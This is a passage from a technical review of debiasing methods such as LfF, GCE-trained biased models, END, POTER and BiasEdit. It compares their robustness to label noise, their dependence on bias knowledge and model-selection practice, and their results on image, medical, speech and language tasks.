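With 10% noise, DENEB reached 62.30% on BAR, compared with 54.37% for ordinary training and 53.62% for LfF. On BFFHQ, where Ahn and Yun made gender the target and age the bias, DENEB reached 75.24%, compared with 71.38% for ordinary training and 54.35% for LfF.

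DENEB includes a denoising step that LfF lacks, which could account for part of DENEB's lead. Ahn and Yun therefore combined the other debiasing methods with several denoising methods on Colored MNIST. DENEB's sampling gave the highest accuracy with every denoising method. Training took about 15 minutes, compared with six for an ordinary network.

### Worse than guessing with two classes

Oh et al. (2022), in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty*, also replace loss with entropy, and give a theoretical reason. They analyse a linear classifier with two classes and many yes-or-no features, where each label is wrong with probability η. The share of wrong labels is at most η among the examples with the highest entropy, but greater than η among those with the highest loss. They also prove that, with enough features, most high-entropy examples have features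 that point only weakly to their true class, or point away from it.

Large networks don't automatically behave like this classifier, because they can memorise wrong labels and are often too confident. END, a method by Oh and colleagues, therefore trains its first network with MAE (GCE with q = 1) plus a penalty for confident predictions. It averages the outputs of several versions of this network saved during training, then repeats the images with the most uncertain predictions in the training set of a second, ordinary network.

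The penalty addresses the difficulty with a colour-only model. In a small artificial test, a network trained with MAE but without the penalty was so confident about the exceptions that its entropy did not identify them. On Waterbirds with 30% wrong labels, exceptions made up to 30% of the images END selected, compared with 5% of the training set.

The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group at three noise rates.

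| Method | Waterbirds, 0% | 10% | 30% | CelebA, 0% | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.7% | 64.8% | 62.9% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 48.5% |
| GCE alone | 67.4% | 66.5% | 66.0% | 50.2% | 52.4% | 52.6% |
| LfF | 71.0% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 78.8% | 8.0% | 5.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6% | 56.5% | 2.7% | 82.2% | 74.8% | 15.1% |
| END | 82.8% | 84.2% | 81.8% | 82.6% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

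With 10% wrong labels on CelebA, LfF's average accuracy over all test images was 21.7%. Random guessing between two classes would give about 50%, so the network had learned to usually give the wrong answer.

LfF's weights can produce this result. Suppose that in a two-class task, 90 of 100 similar images have the right label, and the biased model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 for all 100. If the debiased model is undecided between the classes, the 90 correctly labelled images have a combined weight of 1.3 and the ten mislabelled ones a combined weight of 8.7. With only two classes, all ten have the same wrong label. With ten digit classes, random wrong labels are spread over nine classes and reinforce each other less.

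LfF was much more stable on Waterbirds. But with clean labels, it had improved on ordinary training there by only about two points, so its weights may have had little effect in the first place.

GCE alone protected the network from label noise but left its bias in place, as its two uses would suggest. With 30% of CelebA labels wrong, it raised average accuracy from 85.8% to 92.0%, but accuracy for the worst-performing group stayed near 50%.

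Blending images also offers some protection. In *SelecMix*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2022) blend pairs of images that have the same label but different bias features, or different labels but similar bias features. The blended image takes the label of whichever original is more likely to be an exception. To compare bias features, they train an auxiliary network to place similar images close together, and multiply each pair's loss by p^q, the same kind of factor as in GCE. Their method still outperformed LfF and feature swapping when they added wrong labels, and they suspect that the blending itself provides the robustness. A mislabelled image can still enter a pair, since it too has unusual bias features for its label.

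### Comparing images with a trusted set

More recent methods use a small set of examples with known groups to decide which training images are useful. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) estimates how giving a training example more weight would affect the loss on such a set. When the training labels were noisy, its method gave almost all the mislabelled examples from minority groups weights close to zero. Training on an exception helps a model classify the examples in the small set, while training on a wrong label hurts, even if a biased model has the same loss on both.

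*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents POTER, a method that uses features from a pretrained network, rather than a biased model, to compare the training images of each class with trusted images of that class. For the Waterbirds dataset, the trusted images are normally waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

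The comparison uses optimal transport, which finds the way to move one collection of points onto another that minimizes the total squared distance between their features. The calculation gives each training image a number, f, which indicates how that total would change if the image had more weight. POTER then weights the image in proportion to e^(−f/τ), where τ controls how strongly the weights differ. A landbird on land with the label "waterbird" is far from the trusted waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight, as does a typical waterbird on water.

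With 30% of labels flipped, POTER reached 85.3% accuracy on the worst-off group in Waterbirds and 78.2% in CelebA. END's published figures are 81.8% and 77.8%, so POTER's advantage on CelebA shrinks to 0.4 points at this noise rate. For these tests, Jo and colleagues used a trusted set with equal numbers of typical and exceptional images from each class.

When label noise affected only the minority groups in Waterbirds, raising it from 10% to 60% of their labels lowered POTER's worst-group accuracy from 90.0% to 78.3%. Worst-group accuracy for KNN-RAD, which corrects labels by looking at similar images, fell from 88.1% to 7.5%.

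Noise of this kind would cause a different problem for LfF, which Jo and colleagues did not test. It would hide real exceptions to the background rule instead of creating false ones. For example, a waterbird on land with the label "landbird" agrees with the rule, so a biased model would fit it easily.

POTER needs few trusted images. It still reached 89.8% on Waterbirds without added noise when it had about 60 instead of 599. But someone has to provide those images, a requirement LfF was designed to avoid.

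### Data without a shortcut

Another reviewer of Nam and colleagues' paper asked what LfF would do with an unbiased training set, and guessed that it would concentrate on hard examples. With no shortcut available, the biased model learns the target attribute. It fits clearly written digits and fails on unusual handwriting, ambiguous shapes and mislabeled digits. LfF then gives the clear digits almost no weight, although they are the best source of information about the target.

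In *Rethinking Debiasing*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the harm by training on unbiased versions of two datasets. They also tested a fix in which the biased model trains on images that have been cut into patches and had the patches shuffled.

| Method | Colored MNIST | With shuffled patches | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | With shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.14% | – | 67.91% | – |
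| LfF | 70.19% | 93.18% | 52.04% | 57.29% |
| Feature swapping | 75.24% | 92.24% | 58.50% | 64.58% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 84.14% | 90.02% | 55.64% | 56.28% |

LfF lost 24 points of accuracy on the digits and 16 on the photographs. Filtering the biased model's data with BiasEnsemble helped, but accuracy was still 10 to 12 points below that of ordinary training.

The problem also affects datasets in which only some examples have a shortcut, a feature that strongly suggests a label. Every image in the usual benchmarks has one, but Kuang and colleagues found one in only 8% of examples in COCO, a large photograph collection where skateboards are associated with men, and in 15% of examples in COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores. They call the remaining examples bias-neutral.

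On a version of Colored MNIST with a strong bias that affected few images, LfF lowered accuracy on the unbiased test set from 89.8% to 63.3%. Accuracy on the bias-conflicting images also fell, from 85.2% to 58.0%. The weights recorded during training showed that accuracy fell because the biased model had learned to classify the neutral images, so LfF largely ignored them.

Shuffling patches destroys shape but leaves colour and texture, so the biased model can no longer learn the digits. In the experiment with the rare bias, shuffling raised LfF's accuracy on the unbiased test set by 25.8 points, to about the level of ordinary training. The designer has to know how to destroy the target attribute while keeping the bias, which is easier for digits and colours than for two attributes of a face. Even so, adding the repair to Just Train Twice on CelebA raised worst-group accuracy from 73.1% to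 81.6%.

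## What must be known about the bias, and how results are measured

Shuffling patches helps only if the designer knows which attribute will survive the shuffling. Plain LfF doesn't require this knowledge, and neither of its networks receives a bias label. Still, one reviewer of the 2020 paper by Nam and colleagues strongly disagreed with describing the method as working without any knowledge of the bias.

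### The dispute over human knowledge

LfF treats whatever the network learns quickly as the bias to remove. The reviewer pointed out that someone therefore has to know both that colour is unwanted and that the network learns colour faster than shape.

The reviewer also objected that the experiments used only pairs of attributes that people had defined in advance, such as digit and colour or action and place. Researchers make many small design choices by looking at results on data like these, so a method can end up suited to those particular biases even if it trains without bias labels. The reviewer asked how Nam and colleagues had chosen their settings, including the value of q, which the submission did not give.

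Nam and colleagues replied that they did not claim to do without human knowledge. In their published abstract, they describe using "a cheaper, yet generic form of human knowledge", namely whether the network learns the bias before the target. They took q = 0.7 from the label-noise paper and their other settings from ordinary training. This satisfied the reviewer. Another reviewer, who had liked the paper, lowered their score partly because of the claims about supervision.

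It is easy to check whether a network learns a bias faster than the intended task, but only for someone who has a particular bias in mind. Someone who hasn't noticed that most climbing photographs show rock walls can't check whether a network learns rock walls faster than climbing. They can still run LfF and look at the images that the biased model gets wrong, and Nam and colleagues suggest using these hard examples to discover unknown biases. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to assess whether the method has reduced a risk if the biases remain unidentified.

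If no shortcut is easier to learn than the target, LfF gives the most weight to images that are hard for other reasons, such as those with a shade between two colours when colour is the target. How much harm this does depends on the task. Ahn and colleagues found no harm when colour was the target, probably because so few images are hard in that case. On digits without any shortcut, where the biased model also learns the target, LfF did much worse than ordinary training.

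One experiment in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* used a set of 1,800 X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the target and gender as the bias attribute. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the ordinary network scored 89.4 on bias-aligned patients and 77.2 on bias-conflicting ones. LfF left both scores almost unchanged, at 88.7 and 77.5.

The defence about tuning holds for q but is weaker for the choice of benchmarks. Nam and colleagues told the reviewer that they had used the yes-or-no fact to decide which attribute to treat as the bias. Their experiments therefore cover only cases where the assumption is true, and cannot show how often it is true elsewhere. On CelebA, they used the official validation photographs as the test set.

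Some later methods have more settings to choose, such as BiasEnsemble's threshold for flagging likely exceptions. Lee and colleagues set it to 0.99 on every dataset. In their comparison of five values from 0.9 to 0.999, this one gave the highest accuracy on all four unbiased test sets. Other values lowered accuracy by up to 3.9 points on Dogs & Cats and 2.8 on BFFHQ. Accuracy was higher than plain LfF's at every threshold tested, so the choice somewhat affects the size of the reported gain but not whether there is one.

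### Picking the best epoch

Lee and colleagues take the network's best accuracy on the unbiased test set during each run and report the average over five runs. A user without such a test set cannot tell when in training the network reaches its best accuracy.

Reporting the best accuracy from any epoch favours unstable methods. Suppose we test a network 50 times during training and its accuracy varies randomly around 70% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the 50 values will be about 74.5% on average. For a network with the same average but a standard deviation of 0.5 points, it will be about 71.1%. The unstable method appears more than three points better, although the two are equally good. The real effect would be smaller because successive tests of one network give similar results. Accuracy may also rise and then fall permanently as the network memorises the exceptions,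 and reporting only the best epoch hides this decline.

Zhang and Sabuncu also picked the best epoch, but they used validation images with noisy labels, which a user would have. Uniform label noise compresses all networks' accuracies in the same way, so on average it preserves their ranking. A validation set drawn from biased data can reverse the ranking, because networks that rely on the shortcut also score well on it.

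Seo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *BiasEdit*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained models again with eight existing methods, counting ordinary training as one, and compared two checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from each run: the one that did best on a validation set made from 20% of the biased training data, and the one that did best on the bias-conflicting test images. Choosing by the test images is close to the usual practice. The table gives their results when 1% of the training images were exceptions. "Average" is the mean of the accuracies on bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test images.

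| Dataset and method | Conflicting, chosen by validation | Conflicting, chosen by test | Average, chosen by validation | Average, chosen by test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, ordinary | 37.84% | 40.56% | 68.81% | 70.20% |
| Colored MNIST, LfF | 50.44% | 71.04% | 72.56% | 76.66% |
| Colored MNIST, LfF with BiasEnsemble | 34.13% | 75.29% | 64.43% | 78.30% |
| BFFHQ, ordinary | 54.54% | 58.76% | 76.85% | 78.78% |
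| BFFHQ, LfF | 54.64% | 65.72% | 73.10% | 71.36% |
| BFFHQ, LfF with BiasEnsemble | 55.60% | 73.53% | 70.27% | 75.13% |

With test-based selection, the BFFHQ figures resemble the published ones, and BiasEnsemble leads ordinary training by 15 points on bias-conflicting faces. That lead shrinks to one point with validation-based selection. On Colored MNIST, the same change moves LfF with BiasEnsemble from first place to last and reduces plain LfF's lead over ordinary training on the bias-conflicting digits from 30 points to just under 13.

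The averages are not comparable with accuracy on an unbiased test set of ten digits, where only a tenth of the images are bias-aligned. A network that used only colour would score 10% on such a test set but 50% on this average. On BFFHQ, which has two classes, the two measures are the same. Ordinary training has the highest average of the three methods there under both rules.

Validation on biased data has the opposite fault, because it selects the more biased checkpoint. The two LfF checkpoints on Colored MNIST would score about 94% and 82% on images that were 99% bias-aligned, and the higher-scoring one is 21 points less accurate on the exceptions. So the validation figures understate what LfF can reach, but they are closer to what a user without bias labels would get. The learning rate on Colored MNIST was also ten times the one Nam and colleagues used, which may have made accuracy fluctuate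 more and widened the gap between the checkpoints.

Reporting only bias-conflicting accuracy causes a separate problem when there are two classes. On Dogs & Cats, where most dogs are light and most cats dark, a classifier that simply reverses the fur rule gets all the exceptions right without having learned anything about dogs. Seo and colleagues trained on a version of Dogs & Cats with no exceptions at all and chose checkpoints by bias-conflicting accuracy:

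| Method | Conflicting | Aligned | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 25.83% | 93.51% | 59.67% |
| LfF | 54.43% | 59.75% | 57.09% |
| LfF with BiasEnsemble | 74.91% | 39.00% | 56.96% |
| SelecMix (image blending) | 80.98% | 29.03% | 55.00% |

Ranking by average exactly reverses the ranking by bias-conflicting accuracy. SelecMix and BiasEnsemble seem to have replaced the fur rule with nearly the opposite rule.

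Seo and colleagues' BiasEdit averaged 81.71% in the same test. It uses a pretrained model to list keywords for each image, finds the keyword most informative about the label, and uses an image editor to change that attribute, for example turning a young woman into a young man. The data doesn't need to contain exceptions to the bias, because the pretrained models bring in outside knowledge. A person still has to supply the class name, so that BiasEdit can drop the matching keyword and avoid mistaking the target for the bias.

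Seo and colleagues note that BiasEdit's edited images can also be used for model selection, as a less biased validation set that the other methods lack.

In *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023) argue that methods which train without bias labels still depend on them to select a model. This criticism applies to the chest X-ray paper. Its debiasing method infers the bias labels used in training, but its validation sets contain equal numbers of images from each combination of diagnosis and bias attribute, and building them requires the true labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues instead extract information about the bias from pretrained self-supervised models, and use it both to correct the scores in training and to choose the final model. They report matching or exceeding the accuracy of leading methods validated with bias labels.

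### Several biases at once

Another reviewer asked Nam and colleagues how LfF would work with more than two attributes and several biases. They answered that it should handle combined biases by default, because the method does not involve specifying what the bias is, and cited CelebA, whose photographs contain many correlated attributes. Their CelebA experiment did not test this directly, because they measured accuracy only with respect to gender.

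*An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, by Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, uses a dataset called Biased MNIST. It is much harder than the other dataset of that name, which shows digits on coloured backgrounds. Each image is a grid of nine cells with the digit in one of them, and seven attributes are correlated with the label: the digit's colour and position, the background colour, the shape and colour of distracting objects in other cells, and the type and colour of a texture. Each attribute has its usual value for the digit in 70% of training images and one of nine other values in the rest.

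The comparison covers five methods that use bias labels ("explicit" methods) and two that do not ("implicit" methods). All seven use the same network and the same hyperparameter search. One explicit method is RUBi, whose biased part receives the bias labels directly in this comparison. Invariant risk minimisation is meant to learn features for which a single classifier is best for every group, and spectral decoupling penalises large scores. The third dataset, GQA, consists of questions about pictures, and accuracy on it is the mean over common and rare answers.

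| Method | Bias labels | CelebA hair colour | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | no | 80.3% | 42.0% | 44.8% |
| Extra weight for small groups | yes | 87.4% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| Group DRO | yes | 88.5% | 27.2% | 26.4% |
| RUBi | yes | 87.2% | 38.9% | 24.1% |
| Learning Not to Learn | yes | 79.2% | 40.6% | 28.6% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | yes | 79.8% | 38.7% | 39.3% |
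| LfF | no | 77.8% | 56.6% | 45.1% |
| Spectral decoupling | no | 88.6% | 41.3% | 46.9% |

LfF was the only method that beat ordinary training on Biased MNIST, by almost 15 points, but it was the worst of the eight on CelebA. The CelebA and GQA figures come from single runs, so LfF's lead of 0.3 points on GQA is weak evidence that it works better there.

The explicit methods failed on Biased MNIST for different reasons depending on how many attributes had labels. With labels for one attribute, models trained with group DRO, RUBi or extra weight for small groups relied less on that attribute but still relied on the other six. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) reports a stronger effect on UrbanCars and on the large photograph collection ImageNet, where reducing the use of one shortcut increased the use of others. With labels for all seven attributes, there are ten million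 possible combinations, so most groups are empty and the rest are tiny. All five explicit methods did worse than ordinary training however many attributes had labels. On GQA, group DRO scored 46.9% with two groups and 10.8% with 115.

LfF probably succeeds here because several weak shortcuts combine into a strong one. Its success would otherwise be surprising, because 30% of the images go against any given attribute, and in single-bias experiments LfF did worse than ordinary training when exceptions made up 20%. If the seven attributes vary independently, picking the digit that the largest number of an image's attributes usually accompany gives the right answer for about 97% of the training images. The exceptions to this combined rule are only 3% of the data, a share at which LfF tends to help.

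The same calculation may explain the opposite result on the digits of Ahn and colleagues, where LfF did worse than ordinary training. Those digits also had seven biases, but each had 90% agreement. The vote would therefore be wrong for only about 0.02% of images, leaving almost no exceptions for the biased model to identify.

LfF was much less useful on face images when the data had a second bias. Seo and colleagues built a CelebA task in which smiling is correlated with being female and young. LfF raised accuracy for the worst-off group from 46.90% to 51.08%, but lowered accuracy on images distributed like the training set from 96.62% to 62.15%. LfF with BiasEnsemble scored 34.83% and 38.17% on these two measures, both worse than guessing. Hu and colleagues had found that LfF brought no gain for the worst-off group on their own two-bias version of the smiling task.

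Which attribute a network learns first can also depend on its architecture, even if the data stay the same. In the experiments of Shrestha and colleagues, a convolutional network made little use of the digit's position, and its accuracy differed by only 2.2 to 8.7 points between usual and unusual positions. When they added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the gap grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

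### Sensitivity to tuning and to q

Shrestha and colleagues chose the settings in their main table by accuracy on an unbiased validation set, which again requires bias labels. To see what happens without one, they trained nine versions of each method, with three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and selected among them using the score

Acc(α) = Σ p_g^α Acc_g / Σ p_g^α,

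where p_g is group g's share of the data and Acc_g the accuracy on it. At α = 0 all groups count equally, and at α = 1 they count as they do in the training data. Negative values favour rare groups, and values above 1 exaggerate the training bias. They varied α from −1 to 2.

On CelebA, LfF's accuracy changed considerably with α, both for blond men, the rarest group, and for everyone else. With Group DRO, RUBi and extra weight for small groups, accuracy varied most for blond men. Learning Not to Learn and invariant risk minimisation were the most stable, but they did not improve on ordinary training. On Biased MNIST, the same learning rate and weight decay worked best for every method, and other values lowered accuracy on both typical and untypical images.

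Shrestha and colleagues could not reproduce the published LfF results on CelebA with q = 0.7. Their network reached 86% on blond men but did poorly on the other groups, which would be expected if the exceptions had received too much weight. Oh and colleagues had more success with LfF on CelebA when the labels were correct, so the failure may depend on training details.

Shrestha and colleagues found that q = 0.1 worked best on CelebA. At that value, GCE is almost ordinary cross entropy. An image with a target probability of 0.01 keeps 63% of its weight, compared with 4% at q = 0.7. The biased model is then close to an ordinary network, and Nam and colleagues had found almost no benefit from LfF with such a model. This fits LfF's score of 77.8%, slightly below ordinary training.

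In the tests of score correction and gradient sampling, by contrast, values of q from 0.7 to 0.9 worked best. These studies use different data and apply the biased model in different ways, so they do not show whether CelebA is an exception. Tuning q on new data poses the same problem as choosing the stopping point, because the value that leaves the shortcut in place scores best on a validation set with the same bias as the training data.

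## Medical images, speech and language models

Most experiments with GCE-trained biased models use digits, faces and everyday photographs. Researchers have also tried them on medical scans and recorded speech, where the shortcut can be the hospital or the speaker's gender. In language models, GCE is used to train the final model rather than a biased auxiliary one.

### The hospital as a shortcut for pneumonia

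*Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* uses a training set with scans of 5,000 pneumonia patients from the MIMIC-CXR collection and 5,000 healthy people from the NIH collection. The researchers added 50, 250 or 500 scans each of healthy people from MIMIC-CXR and pneumonia patients from NIH, so about 99%, 95% or 90% of the scans are bias-aligned. They converted every scan to JPEG so that the file format would not become another shortcut.

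When they trained on 500 scans from each of the four combinations, the network relied much less on the hospital, despite having less than a fifth of the data. Balancing the data this way requires knowing where every scan came from. Their method guesses it instead:

1. Train a biased network with GCE at q = 0.7 to detect pneumonia.
2. Find the output threshold that maximises the share of pneumonia patients above it plus the share of healthy people below it. Each scan's side of the threshold becomes its pseudo-bias label.
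3. Count how often pneumonia occurs with each pseudo-bias label, and use these shares to correct the debiased network's scores during training.

If the biased network has learned to recognise the hospital, a scan above the threshold probably comes from MIMIC-CXR, whether or not the patient is ill. In the 95% version, MIMIC-CXR contributes 5,000 scans with pneumonia and 250 without, so the correction for these scans favours "pneumonia" by log(5,000/250), or 3.0. Liu and colleagues use the same correction, because the two formulas differ only by an amount that cancels in the softmax. They update their estimates during training, whereas the X-ray method takes them from a finished biased network.

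A biased network that memorises an exception gives it the wrong pseudo-bias label. The method can therefore repeat the first two steps, training a new network to predict the pseudo-bias labels instead of the diagnoses. Most exceptions now have a label that fits the shortcut, so the new network has fewer exceptions to memorise. The researchers used one round for hospital bias and two for gender bias. They also froze the pretrained layers and trained only three new ones for about 1,000 steps, which probably limited memorisation.

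They report AUC, which is the chance that a network gives a random ill patient a higher score than a random healthy person. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect ranking. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average of the AUCs for bias-aligned and bias-conflicting test scans. The second is the AUC on scans from PadChest, a collection the networks never trained on.

| Method | 90% bias-aligned | 95% | 99% |
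|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.9 / 71.6 | 59.2 / 68.6 | 52.0 / 60.8 |
| LfF | 78.0 / 87.7 | 78.0 / 88.6 | 70.9 / 73.9 |
| Feature swapping | 79.0 / 74.6 | 77.0 / 76.4 | 72.4 / 61.7 |
| Pseudo-bias labels | 80.5 / 90.0 | 78.2 / 82.7 | 75.0 / 78.9 |
| Group DRO, true labels | 79.9 / 90.1 | 79.3 / 90.2 | 79.7 / 89.9 |

When 99% of the training scans were bias-aligned, the ordinary network's AUC was 99.0 on bias-aligned scans and 4.9 on bias-conflicting ones, so it almost always ranked a healthy person from MIMIC-CXR as more likely to have pneumonia than a pneumonia patient from NIH. Training with pseudo-bias labels changed the AUCs to 72.4 and 77.6, respectively.

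The method clearly outperformed LfF at 99% but not at 95%, where it scored 0.2 points higher on the test set and six points lower on PadChest. The researchers observed that PadChest results rose and fell with test-set results. Feature swapping is an exception, since at 90% it scored one point higher than LfF on the test set but 13 points lower on PadChest.

Results were also mixed in the gender experiments, which tested detection of a collapsed lung. When most patients with a collapsed lung were women, pseudo-bias labels raised the AUC on bias-conflicting scans from 76.1 to 81.7. When most were men, the AUC stayed at about 77, although group DRO reached 84.0 with true gender labels.

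### Agreeing and disagreeing with a biased council

Mistakes in pseudo-bias labels carry over into the debiased network. LfF avoids fixed labels, but it gives typical scans very little weight. With two classes, a network that learns mainly from exceptions may reverse the shortcut. In *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid both problems.

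Their biased model is a "council" of 2 to 128 small classifiers on top of one shared network. Each classifier has its own random starting weights and trains with GCE at q = 0.7 on its own random subset of the data. The council averages the classifiers' predictions. Kim and colleagues also trained their committee on random subsets, but with cross entropy.

The debiased model trains at the same time. If p_B is the council's target probability for a scan and p_D is the debiased model's, the loss is

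p_B × (−log p_D) + λ(1 − p_B) × (−log[p_D(1 − p_B) + p_B(1 − p_D)]).

The first term rewards agreement with the council where the council is right, and the second, weighted by λ, rewards disagreement where the council is wrong.

With two classes, disagreeing with a wrong answer means choosing the right one. If p_D is 0.6, ordinary cross entropy is 0.51. With λ = 1, the loss above is also 0.51, whether the council is right with p_B = 0.99 or wrong with p_B = 0.01, so the method is close to ordinary training when λ is 1 and the council is confident. It differs more when the council is unsure. In a small artificial example, it classified the minority points correctly at λ = 1, and ordinary training did not.

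Luo and colleagues prove that the best solution under their loss uses only the target attribute if the council uses only the bias attribute. The proof doesn't show an advantage over cross entropy, though, because every label in their setting equals the target attribute, so a model that fully minimised cross entropy would also use only the target. Shortcuts are a problem because of what a network learns before it reaches that minimum.

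In practice, much depends on λ, which Luo and colleagues chose separately for each dataset. The table gives AUC over all test scans.

| Task and bias | λ | Ordinary training | LfF | Pseudo-bias labels | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, hospital, 90% | 5 | 69.8 | 78.3 | 78.8 | 80.1 |
| Pneumonia, hospital, 95% | 10 | 67.1 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 79.1 |
| Pneumonia, hospital, 99% | 100 | 59.2 | 71.9 | 74.7 | 78.0 |
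| Collapsed lung, mostly men | 1 | 83.8 | 83.5 | 84.1 | 83.6 |
| Collapsed lung, mostly women | 0.1 | 82.9 | 83.2 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Collapsed lung, chest drain | 1 | 81.4 | 79.8 | 80.9 | 82.6 |
| Heart disease, age | 300 | 72.4 | 61.8 | 71.2 | 74.2 |

For pneumonia, the bias-aligned scans outnumber the exceptions by 10, 20 and 100 to one, and the chosen values of λ are 5, 10 and 100. With these settings, a confident council multiplies the loss on the exceptions until both groups count about equally, which is roughly what someone with bias labels would do. But choosing λ this way requires either knowledge of the imbalance or a suitable validation set, and the validation sets for hospital and gender bias contained equal numbers from every group.

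The value of 0.1 for one of the gender tasks is harder to explain, because it gives exceptions less weight than typical scans. The AUC on bias-conflicting scans still rose from 76.1 to 81.9, so extra weight on the exceptions cannot be the reason for the gain.

In the chest-drain task, most patients with a collapsed lung have a drain, the usual treatment, and no healthy person has one. A network that detects the drain identifies patients who are already being treated. For patients without a drain, the council raised the AUC from 75.3 to 77.0, while LfF lowered it to 72.8.

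Averaged over all seven tasks, the council reached 80.4, compared with 78.8 for pseudo-bias labels, 76.7 for LfF and 73.8 for ordinary training. Nearly half of its lead over LfF comes from the heart-disease task, which uses abdominal CT scans to predict illness within a year. Only 228 of the 5,227 training patients became ill, and even among those over 60 the rate was below 9%. A model that used only age would therefore predict "healthy" for everyone. It would be wrong about every ill patient, whatever their age, so its errors would do little to identify the patients who go against the age pattern. The large λ probably mainly compensated for the rarity of the disease. Even with the council, the AUC on bias-conflicting patients was only 37.2, which is worse than guessing.

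Neither set of medical experiments tests the same method with cross entropy instead of GCE in the biased model, so how much GCE contributes to these results is unknown.

### Gender bias in emotion recognition

*EMO-Debias* compares 13 debiasing methods on recordings of speech. One dataset, MSP-Podcast, contains real podcasts with eight emotions, and the other, CREMA-D, contains acted sentences with six. For the main comparison, the researchers removed recordings until one gender outnumbered the other 20 to 1 for each emotion. The podcast training set, for example, has 3,357 angry clips from men and 167 from women, but 2,051 sad clips from women and 102 from men. The test sets keep their original mix.

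Several people rated each clip, and their votes form its label. A clip might be 60% angry and 40% neutral. To handle such labels, the researchers compute GCE for each emotion and weight it by that emotion's share of the votes, y_j:

Σ y_j(1 − p_j^q)/q, with q = 0.7.

With divided votes, GCE exaggerates the differences between label shares even for a single clip, which changes how the biased model behaves. For the clip above, the loss is lowest when the model gives "angry" about 79% rather than its 60% share. The model's cross entropy on the clip is then 0.77, and the lowest possible value is 0.67. LfF compares the cross entropies of its two models, so a clip with divided votes keeps a weight of about one half even when both models fit it as well as they can. A clip with a single label can have a weight near zero if it fits the shortcut.

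Three of the 13 methods use GCE: LfF, feature swapping and the focal-style weighting of Vandenhirtz and colleagues. The table compares them with ordinary training and two other methods. Low-variance regularisation pulls together the features of each emotion and needs no gender labels, while gender reweighting gives more weight to the rarer gender. The first number is the F1 score averaged over emotions. The second is the gender gap, the typical difference between men and women in the share of an emotion's clips that the network detects. WavLM and XLSR are pretrained speech encoders that the researchers kept frozen.

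| Method | Podcasts, WavLM | Acted, WavLM | Podcasts, XLSR | Acted, XLSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.43 / 0.19 | 0.65 / 0.28 | 0.41 / 0.18 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| LfF | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.66 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.14 | 0.67 / 0.25 |
| Focal-style weighting | 0.44 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.27 | 0.40 / 0.15 | 0.67 / 0.27 |
| Feature swapping | 0.42 / 0.18 | 0.65 / 0.26 | 0.36 / 0.13 | 0.66 / 0.21 |
| Low-variance regularisation | 0.43 / 0.18 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.42 / 0.25 | 0.66 / 0.17 |
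| Gender reweighting | 0.37 / 0.08 | 0.65 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.07 | 0.67 / 0.14 |

With WavLM, the GCE-based methods hardly changed the gap, although a much smaller one was possible: training on equal numbers of men and women lowered it to 0.08 for podcasts and 0.10 for acted speech. With XLSR, the GCE-based methods did better on podcasts. Feature swapping also helped on acted speech, but it lowered the F1 score on podcasts by 0.05.

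The researchers nevertheless call LfF one of the two most robust methods, because it beat ordinary training on all four of their fairness measures. To two decimals, though, four of its eight results with WavLM tie with ordinary training. Gender reweighting narrowed the gap much more than LfF in every column. It needs gender labels, and it lowered F1 by 0.05 to 0.06 on podcasts, but barely lowered it on acted speech.

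The biased models may have helped so little because each gender is paired with several emotions, and gender alone isn't enough to predict which one. In the podcast training set, a model that used only gender would do best by labeling every man neutral and every woman sad, which is right for 55% of the clips. It would get the other 45% wrong, although only 5% of the clips go against the gender pattern. Clark and colleagues had the same problem in their language task, where the shortcut could rule out an answer but seldom identify the right one.

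### Biased models in language understanding

In language understanding, researchers mostly make a model biased by restricting it. They give it hand-made features such as the words two sentences share, use a very small network, or train it on little data or for only a few epochs, as *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes. The paper mentions GCE only in connection with LfF.

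Product of experts, a common way to use the biased model, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each answer during training and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. If the two sentences share all their words, the biased model might give "follows" a probability of 0.9 and each other answer 0.05. If the main model gives the three answers equal probability, the combined probabilities are also 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. Training on this pair then changes the main model only slightly if "follows" is correct, but much more if "contradicts" is correct. After training, the main model makes predictions without the biased model.

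Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so product of experts is a form of score correction that uses the biased model's probabilities in place of counted shares. It works best if those probabilities match the real shares. GCE exaggerates these probabilities, so cross entropy could be a better choice for training the biased model here.

Jeon and colleagues also train their "bias experts" without GCE, using weighted cross entropy instead. Each expert is a small yes-or-no classifier for one answer. Jeon and colleagues had observed that yes-or-no classifiers learned the shortcuts faster and the intended features later than classifiers choosing among all the answers. The loss weights each example whose label is the expert's own answer by q^α, where q here is another biased model's confidence.

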